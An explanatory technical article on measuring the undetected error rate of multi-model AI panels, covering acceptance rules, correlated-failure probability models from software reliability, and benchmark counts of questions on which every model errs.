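# The undetected error rate of multi-model panels: how it is measured and how it depends on task complexity

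## What counts as an undetected wrong answer

A multi-model panel is a group of two or more AI models that each answer or judge the same task, together with a rule for combining their outputs. Developers build panels because language models state wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so the text alone gives a reader little evidence of whether an answer is correct. Agreement among several models provides some further evidence. If enough members agree, the system releases the answer; otherwise it passes the task on, typically to a person or a more expensive system. Sometimes, however, the members agree on a wrong answer, and the output looks the same as when they agree on a right one. The undetected error rate measures how often this happens.

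### Panels and acceptance rules

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses a typical panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved each problem once without seeing the others' work. A program then grouped equivalent final answers, using symbolic or numerical equality in mathematics and the chosen letter in multiple choice. The level of agreement is the share of members in the largest group. Some panels judge answers instead of producing them. Each member approves or rejects a candidate answer, and a wrong verdict counts as a wrong answer.

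The acceptance rule determines whether the panel's answer is released or the task is passed on. Unanimity requires all members to give the same answer, while a majority rule requires more than half to do so. A panel can also release its most common answer every time, in which case it passes on no tasks.

Several samples from one model are not a panel in this sense, but the arithmetic is similar and the literature often discusses the two together. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled a single model eight times on each question of MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. All eight samples agreed in the first round on 746 questions, about 59% of the set, and 100 of those 746 answers were wrong. No signal computed from the votes can distinguish the 100 wrong answers from the 646 correct ones, because the samples were unanimous on all of them. The same is true of any unanimous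 panel, which is why its wrong answers are called "undetected".

### Four outcomes and three rates

Each task has one of four outcomes, since the panel either releases its most common answer or passes the task on, and that answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a panel under a unanimity rule receives 1,000 tasks and releases 800 answers, of which 12 are wrong. On the other 200 tasks, the most common answer would have been right 130 times.

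| | Leading answer right | Leading answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 788 | 12 | 800 |
| Passed on | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of tasks on which the panel releases an answer, here 80%. The undetected error rate, U for short, is the share of all tasks on which it releases a wrong answer: 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The accepted-answer error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong: 12 in 800, or 1.5%. One identity connects them:

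U = coverage × accepted-answer error rate

U excludes the 70 wrong answers in the lower row because the panel's disagreement kept them from being accepted. The rule also rejects the 130 right answers in that row, so someone else has to do work the panel could have done. U also excludes any mistakes made by whoever handles these 200 tasks afterwards.

These quantities come from research on classifiers that may decline to answer, where they have several names. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces the trade-off between error and rejection to Chow in 1970, and the definitions of coverage and "selective risk" to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Selective risk is the accepted-answer error rate, or the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system accepted it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues,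 2024) distinguishes it from "generalized risk", which is U, the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calls U the "accepted-error mass".

Whether to use U or the accepted-answer error rate depends on what the reader needs to know. A patient who has received a released answer needs the accepted-answer error rate, and Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for roughly that purpose. An operator who sends 10,000 tasks a month through the panel and wants to know how many wrong answers will come out needs U. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu's panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and wrong, according to the answer key, on 6 of those. U is therefore 3.0%, but the accepted-answer error rate, which is the chance that a given unanimous answer was wrong, is 23%, almost eight times as high.

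The two rates can rank panels differently. If a second panel released only 400 of the 1,000 answers above, and 8 of those were wrong, it would have a lower U (0.8%) but a higher accepted-answer error rate (2.0%) than the first. A panel that released nothing would have a U of zero, so U means little without the coverage.

If an operator relaxes the rule from unanimity to a majority, the panel still releases every answer it released before, so U can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. The accepted-answer error rate can rise or fall. Wang and colleagues point out that it can fall when the panel answers more questions.

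### All wrong, wrong together, and outvoted

Papers on panels often use "failing together" to mean different events. For example, suppose a panel of four models answers a multiple-choice question whose correct option is B. If they answer A, C, D and A, all four are wrong, but no answer has a majority. If they answer A, A, A and A, all four are wrong in the same way. If they answer A, A, A and B, the majority is wrong, but one model is right.

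The all-wrong rate, W, is the share of tasks on which every member is wrong, whether or not the wrong answers match. Chen (2026) writes it as β in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The unanimous-wrong rate, which Liu calls the shared-error floor, is the share of tasks on which every member gives the same wrong answer. The two rates differ when members give different wrong answers to the same task. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a short proof that a panel can reach high agreement on a wrong answer only if errors concentrate on that answer rather than spreading over many. On yes/no tasks the two rates are equal, because each question has only one wrong answer.

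How U relates to W depends on the acceptance rule. If a panel releases only unanimous answers, it releases a wrong one only when every member gave that same wrong answer. U therefore equals the unanimous-wrong rate and cannot exceed W. A panel that must always release one of its members' answers will release a wrong one whenever every member is wrong, so its U is at least W. Chen states this limit in terms of accuracy: no vote, cascade or router (a program that picks one model per question) can be right more often than 1 − W.

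A majority rule that abstains when no answer has a majority lies between these cases. Its U can be lower than W, because members that are all wrong may scatter their answers, or higher, because a correct minority can be outvoted. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed the 28 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 6 of 10 objects. In the worst arrangement for majority voting, all three are right on four objects and exactly one is right on each of the other six. W is zero because at least one classifier is right on every object. But the majority is wrong on six objects, and if these are yes/no tasks, the two wrong votes match and U is 60%. A unanimity rule applied to the same outputs would release four answers, all of them right.

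The best arrangement for majority voting works poorly for a panel that must be unanimous. Two of the three classifiers are right on each of nine objects and none is right on the tenth, so the majority is 90% accurate. On yes/no tasks, however, all three agree only on the tenth object, so a unanimity rule would release a single answer, and it would be wrong. Each classifier is 60% accurate in both arrangements, which differ only in how the errors overlap.

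Outvoting also occurs outside constructed cases. Chen formed all 455 three-model panels from a pool of 15 models and found that, on a hard question set, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member. The members differed in quality, so two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### What independence would imply

The usual argument for panels rests on multiplying error rates. Suppose that three models are each wrong on 10% of tasks and that their errors are independent, meaning that whether one model errs on a task does not change the probability that the others do. All three are then wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of tasks, or one in a thousand. A fourth such model would lower W to one in ten thousand.

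On yes/no tasks, a unanimity rule would release the 72.9% of answers on which all three models are right and the 0.1% on which all three are wrong. Coverage would be 73%, U 0.1% and the accepted-answer error rate about 0.14%. If each question had four options and wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, three wrong models would choose the same option one time in nine, and U would drop to about 0.01%. Majority voting also reduces errors, but by less. In Kuncheva and colleagues' table, the majority is correct 97.2% of the time with three independent members of 90% accuracy and 99.91% with nine.

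The members' accuracy alone does not determine W. Three models that are each wrong on 10% of tasks may be wrong on exactly the same tasks, and then W is 10%, a hundred times the figure for independent errors. They may also never all be wrong at once. The possible range is wider for majority voting, because errors that overlap in pairs can make the majority wrong on 15% of tasks, which is worse than any single member. The calculation therefore assumes that errors coincide no more often than they would by chance. Error correlation measures the excess, and it has to be found by testing real models. After reviewing evidence of substantial correlation, Tan concludes that agreement among models is a signal that needs calibration and does not guarantee correctness.

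### What a measured rate belongs to

A value of U applies to a specific combination of task class, panel, acceptance rule and grading method. If any of these changes, using the old value needs further justification.

A task class is a defined population of tasks, together with how often each occurs in use. A panel's overall U depends on both the tasks and their frequencies. Suppose a panel has a U of 0.5% on routine requests and 8% on difficult ones. If 10% of requests are difficult, the overall rate is 1.25%. If that share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 2.75%, even though no model has become worse. Engineers who measure software reliability face the same problem, so they choose test cases according to a profile of actual use. Public question sets seldom come with such a profile.

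The answer format is also part of the task class. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions first as multiple choice and then with the options removed. In multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. In free response, every model got the same 10 questions wrong, so W rose from zero to 12.7%. The grading also changed, since a program read the multiple-choice letters but a panel of five AI judges marked the free responses. A W of 12.7% does not imply a U of 12.7% under unanimity, because models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways.

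The panel means specific versions of specific models with specific prompts. Tan notes that statistical guarantees hold only under stated sampling assumptions and for the calibrated configuration. This is a practical difficulty for anyone who uses hosted models, because their exact outputs may shift when the provider updates them, as Liu warns.

When Liu's panel changed its acceptance rule on GPQA to release every answer on which at least three of the four members agreed, coverage rose from 13% to 31%. U, measured against the same answer key, rose from 3.0% to 9.6%.

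Grading is the easiest of the four to overlook, but it can matter most when U is small. Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel was marked wrong and found that the panel was right on two of them. In one, the models had given the correct pH values in a sentence, but the marking program expected a bare list. Without those two questions, U falls by a third, to 2.0%. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images and counted the questions on which every readable answer was the same option and the key gave another. An early version of their software, which had filled in answers from the key, reported 12 such questions. The repaired version reported 134. On 17 of the 134, only two of the three models had given a readable answer, so the count also depends on whether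 an unreadable reply blocks unanimity or is ignored.

Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates because each could be an error that the models share or an error in the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) re-examined samples from fifteen widely used question sets and found flaws in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On most of the fifteen sets, more than half of the apparent model failures came from faulty questions or labels. This is a serious problem for measuring panels because competent models will tend to agree with one another against a wrong key, and each such case looks like an undetected error. If the key is wrong on 1% of tasks and the panel is unanimously right on all of those tasks, the measured U is one percentage point too high, which is nearly as large as the 1.2% in the example above.

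Errors in the answer key can also hide failures, because a panel's wrong answer is recorded as correct if it matches the key. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the key, and they acknowledge that this method misses any flawed question on which every model agreed with the key.

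## Probability models of models failing together

The probability models that replace the assumption of independent errors come mostly from software engineering. In the late 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification so that a system can run the versions side by side and compare their outputs. They hoped that teams who did not communicate would make different mistakes. Evaluating such a system requires working out how often the versions fail together. The resulting theory applies to AI panels almost unchanged, with an AI model in place of a version and a task in place of an input.

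Most of these models give W, which for a unanimity rule on yes/no tasks is also U.

### Tasks that differ in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that each input has its own failure probability. They imagined a population of programmers who could all write the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty of the input. Suppose that a project picks two versions from this population at random. On any given input each fails with probability θ, and knowing that one failed tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over inputs as they occur in use gives

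P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ, or the failure rate of a single version. The second step is just the definition of variance. Since a variance cannot be negative, two versions fail together at least as often as independence implies. They fail exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

Versions do not fail independently even when they are picked independently. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two similar coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone chooses the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. If the first coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition is a little more likely, and so is another tail.

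The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. A single member is wrong on 5.9% of tasks. All three members of a panel are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ of tasks, or 1.25%, which is about 60 times the rate expected if each member failed independently on 5.9% of tasks.

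| Members | All wrong | If errors were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.51% | 0.35% | 7 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.021% | 61 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 0.0012% | 516 |

If one member is wrong, the task is hard with probability 85%, so a second member is wrong with probability 42.5% instead of 5.9%. Once two members are wrong, the task is almost certainly hard, so each further member only halves W, whereas under independence it would divide W by 17.

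A low failure rate does not make independence a better approximation. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of demands, the occasions on which a safety system must act, never cause any version to fail. A single version fails on 0.58% of all demands. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.0034% of demands. They actually do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, because the failures are concentrated in a few difficult demands.

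Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in majority voting, where difficulty has a different effect. On a task with difficulty 0.5, a majority of any odd number of members fails half the time. In the 90/10 example, a majority of three therefore fails on 5.03% of tasks, which is hardly better than a single member. Adding members can lower this rate toward 5% but not below it. If members failed independently, the rate would be 1.0% for three members and close to zero for many.

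When a task's difficulty is above 0.5, adding members makes the majority more likely to fail. Suppose that versions fail 60% of the time on one task in a hundred and never fail on the rest. A single version fails on 0.60% of tasks, a majority of three on 0.65%, and a very large majority on nearly 1%. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting does not hurt on average if no task has a difficulty above 0.5. The example shows that an average failure rate below 0.5 does not guarantee this. Even where voting helps, reaching a target failure rate can take many more versions than it would if they failed independently. For one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, with an average failure rate of 0.02%, bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

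These results are averages over the versions that the population might produce, so two particular versions that fail on entirely different inputs do not refute the theory. For AI, the closest match is repeated sampling from one model. If the prompt and settings stay fixed, the samples are independent given the task, and θ is the model's error rate on that task. The formula then holds exactly, without assuming a hypothetical population. A panel of different models fits less well because tasks that are hard for one model may not be hard for another.

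### Members built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for this by giving each development method its own difficulty function. One team might have to use a different programming language, for example, or a different way of testing. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

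The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If each task is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Suppose each method has a failure probability of 0.5 on its own hard tasks, which make up 10% of all tasks, and 0.01 on the rest. Each version is then wrong on 5.9% of tasks, as before, but the rate at which both are wrong depends on how much the two sets of hard tasks overlap.

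| Tasks that are hard for both methods | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% of all tasks (complete overlap) | 2.51% |
| 5% | 1.31% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

Chance would produce an overlap of 1%, which gives exactly the joint failure rate of independent versions. With no overlap, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They discuss data from two experiments with redundant programs, one giving a positive covariance and the other a negative one, but describe the negative case as rather contrived. Even without that assumption, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair cannot exceed the average of the joint failure rates of two A versions and of two B versions, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. Mixing methods of similar quality therefore helps, or at least does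 no harm, if the system fails only when both versions do.

Littlewood and Miller extended this to larger systems that fail only if every version fails. If five versions are built using three equally good methods, A, B and C, the pattern AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no such simple rule for majority voting among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues note that in some constructed cases, a majority vote among versions from three different methods does worse than a vote among three versions from one method, which in turn does worse than a single version.

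Diversity also has to be weighed against accuracy. A pair of excellent but similar versions can fail together more often than a pair of worse versions with different weaknesses. But the diverse pair can fail together more often if one of its members is bad enough. In an AI panel, a less accurate member can also reduce coverage. In the 90/10 example, suppose that a model that is wrong on 40% of tasks, regardless of their difficulty, replaces the second member. The rate at which both are wrong, U, falls slightly, from 2.51% to 2.36%, so choosing by U alone would favor the worse model. But on yes/no tasks the two members now agree only 59% of the time instead of 93%, so the accepted-answer error rate rises from 2.7% to 4.0%.

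The same formula applies to two specific models if one replaces each difficulty with a record of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance of these records rescaled so that 0 means no association and 1 means that the two models are wrong on exactly the same tasks. For two models with the same error rate p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of tasks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The first two members of the original 90/10 panel have an error correlation of 0.39.

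### A cause that all members share

In the 90/10 example W would eventually become negligible, because each member still has an even chance on hard tasks. It stops falling if there are tasks on which every member is bound to fail, for instance because the prompt that they all receive contains a false statement. The common-shock model describes this case. With probability c a shared cause makes all members fail at once, and otherwise each fails independently with probability r. For n members,

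W = c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not, so W falls towards c but never below it. Suppose each member is wrong on 10% of tasks and a shared cause accounts for one of those ten percentage points. Then c is 1%, r is about 9.1%, and W is 1.82% for two members, 1.07% for three and 1.00% for five or more. If errors were independent, five members would all be wrong on one task in 100,000. Here they are all wrong on about one in 100, even though the error correlation between any two members is only 0.09. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of a component's failures, here 10%, the beta factor.

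This model is the special case of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which a share c of tasks has difficulty 1 and all other tasks have difficulty r. In the general model, as members are added, W approaches the share of tasks on which failure is certain.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the common-shock model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The shared cause is a component that the auditor and the audited system have in common, such as the underlying model, the alignment data, the tools or the hosting. Each shared component has its own probability of making both systems miss a fault. If two components do so independently, with probabilities of 1% and 2%, c is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. Adding auditors that share both components cannot reduce the rate of missed faults below that figure. By contrast, if the audited system misses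 10% of faults, a single auditor that independently misses 10% would reduce the rate to 1%.

The weak point of this comparison is its assumption of independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model assumes zero correlation when two systems share no components. Such systems may still miss the same faults because those faults are hard to find, so replacing a shared component may remove less correlation than the model suggests.

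Under a unanimity rule, c is also a lower limit on U if the shared cause leads every member to the same wrong answer, as a false statement in the prompt might well do. This does not hold if the shared cause only confuses the members.

### From all wrong to wrong in the same way

Liu's law of 2026 covers this last step. It predicts the unanimous-wrong rate from three quantities measured on graded tasks: the members' average accuracy a, their average error correlation ρ, and the attractor rate s. An attractor answer is a wrong answer that several models tend to give when they err, and s is the probability that a member that errs gives it.

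The derivation starts from Eckhardt and Lee's idea that difficulty varies between tasks, and assumes that this variation follows a Beta distribution. This family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 can describe anything from nearly equal difficulty to a sharp split between easy and impossible tasks. Liu states the distribution for the probability of a right answer. Difficulty is the probability of a wrong answer, and its distribution has mean 1 − a and variance a(1 − a)/(k + 1), where k controls the spread. Dividing the variance by a(1 − a) gives the error correlation, ρ = 1/(k + 1), so k = 1/ρ − 1.

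The probability that all n members are wrong is the average of θⁿ. For a Beta distribution this is a product of n fractions, and each fraction is the probability that the next member is wrong given that all the earlier ones were. Finally, the law assumes that each wrong member gives the attractor answer independently with probability s, and that other wrong answers never match. This adds a factor of sⁿ:

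U = sⁿ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + n − 1) / (k + n − 1)]

For three members with an accuracy of 0.9, a correlation of 0.3 and an attractor rate of 0.5, k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.233. The three fractions are 0.10, the chance that the first member is wrong; 0.37, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is; and 0.515, the chance that the third is wrong when the other two are. Their product, W, is 1.9%. Multiplying W by 0.5³ gives a U of about 0.24%. Under independence W would be 0.1% and U 0.0125%, so correlation makes both about 19 times higher.

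The same assumptions also give the results for other acceptance rules, because they determine how often zero, one, two or three members are wrong.

| Rule | Coverage | U | U if errors were independent | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 79.4% | 0.24% | 0.0125% | 0.30% |
| At least two agree | 95.0% | 2.3% | 0.73% | 2.4% |

Relaxing the rule here adds nearly 16 percentage points of coverage and makes undetected errors almost ten times as common. Most of the new errors occur when one member is right and the other two give the attractor answer.

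In this formula, the unanimous-wrong rate U, which Liu calls a floor, is a floor only for a panel of a given size. A fourth member with the same statistics would lower U from 0.24% to 0.07%, and more members would bring it towards zero. The Beta distribution allows for very hard tasks but not for a fixed share of tasks on which failure is certain. If such tasks exist, the law will underestimate U for large panels.

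Using a single attractor rate is also a simplification, because a question may have several popular wrong answers. Liu therefore gives a second version of the law that replaces the factor sⁿ with s₁ⁿ + s₂ⁿ + …, with one term for each attractor. Four-option questions with evenly spread errors have three attractors, each with a rate of one third. In the worked example, splitting the attractor rate of 0.5 equally between two answers would cut U from 0.24% to 0.06%.

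Both versions assume that attractors are equally strong on every task, which can fail for the same reason as the assumption of equal difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks have an attractor that every wrong member chooses and the other half have none, regardless of difficulty. The average attractor rate is still 0.5, but three wrong members now match half the time instead of one time in eight, and U is 0.95% instead of 0.24%. The measurement of s may err in the other direction, because Liu takes the share of wrong answers that fall in the largest wrong group, and a lone wrong answer is the largest wrong group by default. On easy question sets, where lone errors are common, this can make s look higher than it is. Even so, the version with several attractors predicted unanimous-wrong rates on seven question sets to within about one percentage point on average.

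### What pairwise correlation leaves open

All of these probability models need some assumption about how errors combine beyond pairs. Published tests often report only each model's error rate and the correlation between each pair, and these do not determine W for panels of three or more models.

Consider three models that are each wrong on 10% of tasks, with each pair wrong together on 3%. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.22. Here are two ways in which this can happen on 1,000 tasks:

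| | No model wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 790 | 120 | 90 | 0 |
| Second panel | 760 | 210 | 0 | 30 |

In the first panel, each model is wrong alone on 40 tasks and on 30 more with each of the other two, for a total of 100. In the second, each is wrong alone on 70 tasks and together with both others on 30, again a total of 100. Each pair is jointly wrong on 30 tasks in both panels, but W is zero in the first and 3% in the second, and panels can be built with any value in between. Liu's difficulty curve would give 1.3% for these figures and the common-shock model 2.5%, and the pairwise data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

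On yes/no tasks, both panels are also unanimous on the same number of tasks, 790. All 790 answers are right in the first panel, but 30 are wrong in the second. An operator who knew every model's accuracy, every pairwise correlation and the coverage could not tell which panel was in use. Under a majority vote, the first panel would do worse than the second, releasing 90 wrong answers instead of 30.

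Chen proves that, for any panel of three or more models, joint distributions of errors can have the same individual error rates and the same results for every pair but different values of W, so no statistic calculated from pairs alone can identify W. The proof uses three models that are each wrong half the time, with each pair wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlation between any two is zero. If the models were completely independent, W would be one in eight. But W is zero if exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the tasks and none on the rest, and one in four if all three are wrong on a quarter of the tasks and exactly one is wrong on the rest. Chen acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old, and Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned in 1985 whether a single correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together.

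Pairwise data do limit W, which cannot exceed the joint failure rate of any pair and so is at most 3% in the example. High correlations also set a lower limit. If each pair were wrong together on 6% of tasks instead of 3%, W would have to lie between 2% and 6%. Each model's overlaps with the other two would add up to 12% of tasks, but each model is wrong on only 10%, so all three would have to be wrong together on at least 2%.

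For larger panels the choice of model matters much more. The common-shock example above, with an error rate of 10% and c at 1%, has a correlation of exactly 1/11. Putting the same error rate and correlation into Liu's difficulty distribution gives these values of W:

| Members | Independent errors | Beta-distributed difficulty | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.45% | 1.07% |
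| 5 | 0.001% | 0.050% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.0011% | 1.00% |

The last two columns are identical for pairs, so testing models two at a time cannot show which column is more accurate. For panels of ten, the columns differ by a factor of more than 900.

Chen proves a similar result for the single-factor Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of correlated events. In this copula, each AI model has a hidden score on each task, made up of a shared part and a private part, and it makes an error when the score crosses a threshold. Fitted to pairs from a common-shock process, the copula predicts the right W for two members. As the panel grows, however, its predictions fall towards zero while the true rate levels off at c, so the ratio of the true rate to the predicted one grows without limit. For real models, the size of the gap depends on how common such shared failures are. On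 one set of mathematics problems, Chen found that all 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as the fitted copula predicted.

Comparing published correlations requires knowing which kind each one is. The copula uses the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers. On those same mathematics problems, the average correlation was 0.78 for the hidden scores and 0.53 for the records. When 0.53 was used in the copula, the observed rate was 32 times the predicted rate instead of 2.5 times.

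### The effective number of votes

Papers on panels also use correlation to calculate an effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them gives less information than interviewing ten strangers.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* derives it from the variance of an average, as follows. Record each vote as 0 or 1, and suppose that each equals 1 with probability p and that every pair has correlation ρ. One vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The average of n votes contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n², so its variance is

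p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, three members count as 1.9 independent votes and nine as 2.6. As n grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation no panel counts as more than 3.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same limit to argue that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of similar auditors provides the equivalent of more than two independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to the errors of nine AI judges.

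The formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it can be used, for example, to work out how precisely a panel's average score estimates the score a much larger panel of the same kind would give. It is less directly related to the accuracy of a majority vote, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests that relationship by experiment instead of deriving it.

The effective number of votes does not determine W, the chance of a unanimous error. It is based on the variance of the average vote, which depends only on single votes and pairs, whereas W depends on how all n members err together. Raising the error rate to the power of the effective number of votes can therefore give a W that is far too low. The ten-member panels in the last table both have exactly 5.5 effective votes, and with an error rate of 10% this calculation gives a W of 0.0003%. The actual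 figures are 0.0011% with Beta-distributed difficulty and 1.00% with a common shock. The calculation can fail even when the correlation is zero. The three models in Chen's proof count as three full votes, yet they can all be wrong together on a quarter of tasks, twice as often as three independent models with the same error rate.

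## Tests on questions with known answers

The probability models above can give very different values of W from the same pairwise data. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by counting joint failures directly. They give several models the same questions, mark the answers against a key, and count the questions on which every model was wrong or every model gave the same wrong answer.

Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, reports a small early test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B checked 78 questions that a language model had written for India's civil service examination, and the system approved an item only if all three chose the same answer. It approved 45, and human experts judged 2 of those wrong. Coverage was therefore 58%, U was 2.6% and the accepted-answer error rate was 4.4%. Both error rates are very rough because they are based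 on only two errors. Later studies use far more models and questions, but joint failures are so rare that many of their rates are also based on only a few cases.

### How often a whole pool is wrong

Chen ran the largest of these counts, with up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B. Each row below includes only questions for which every model in its pool has a graded answer.

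| Question set | Format | Models | Questions | All models wrong | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Free response | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level of the same family) | Free response | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | Program | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% |
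| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | Multiple choice | 15 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |

W is lowest on multiple choice, largely because models can guess correctly. If 52 models knew nothing about a four-option question and guessed independently, all of them would miss it about three times in ten million. A W of zero for a pool of that size is therefore weak evidence of what the models know. It is also a poor guide to how a panel of four would do, because four models guessing the same way would all miss such a question 32% of the time.

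The two GPQA rows come from the format comparison described earlier. Among the 11 models in both runs, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when Chen removed the answer options, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. The smaller pool in the free-response run could also have raised W, since 18 models have fewer chances of a right answer than 52. But even 18 models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time, so most of the rise probably comes from the format.

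The size of the rise is much less certain, because it depends on how many of the five AI judges had to approve a free response for it to count as correct. Chen required a majority. W would have been 3.8% if one approval had been enough and 24.1% if all five had been required. Chen also left out 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model had no usable answer. The remaining models did worse on those questions than on the others, so W for the full set is probably higher.

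### What correlations predict

Chen also used the Gaussian copula from the previous section to test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted these counts. Each model's error rate sets the threshold for its hidden score. For each pair of models, Chen then found the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between hidden scores that reproduces how often both models were wrong. The copula uses the thresholds and the average correlation to give the probability that all 67 models err at once.

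The correlation between right/wrong records is lower, so using it instead makes joint failures look too rare. Suppose that two models are each wrong on half of all tasks and that both are wrong on a third. Their records then have a correlation of (1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4), or 0.33. To produce the same joint failures, their hidden scores need a correlation of 0.5. A copula with a correlation of 0.33 would predict that both are wrong on 30.4% of tasks instead of 33.3%. For two models this is a small error, but it compounds as the pool grows. These are the predictions for all 67 models on MATH-500:

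| Basis of the prediction | W |
|---|---|
| Correlation of right/wrong records (0.53), wrongly used for hidden scores | 0.16% |
| Average tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% |
| A separate tetrachoric correlation for every pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which allows more joint extremes | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the wrong correlation. The corrected Gaussian predictions are still less than half the observed rate, and Chen attributes the rest to a common shock.

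When Chen drew random subsets of models, the gap grew with the size of the pool, as the theory predicts. The gap is therefore probably much smaller for a panel of three or four models than for 67. On the programming problems, with 18 models, the observed rate was 3.1 times the rate predicted from the average correlation and 1.7 times the rate predicted from separate correlations for each pair, though both ratios are based on only five problems.

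### How often a panel agrees on a wrong answer

Liu measured how often four models gave the same wrong answer, which is closer to what an operator needs. The table gives the results under a unanimity rule, along with the U that Liu's law predicts.

| Question set | Questions | Coverage | U | Predicted U | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
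| MATH-500 | 500 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 53.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 48.0% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 29.8% |

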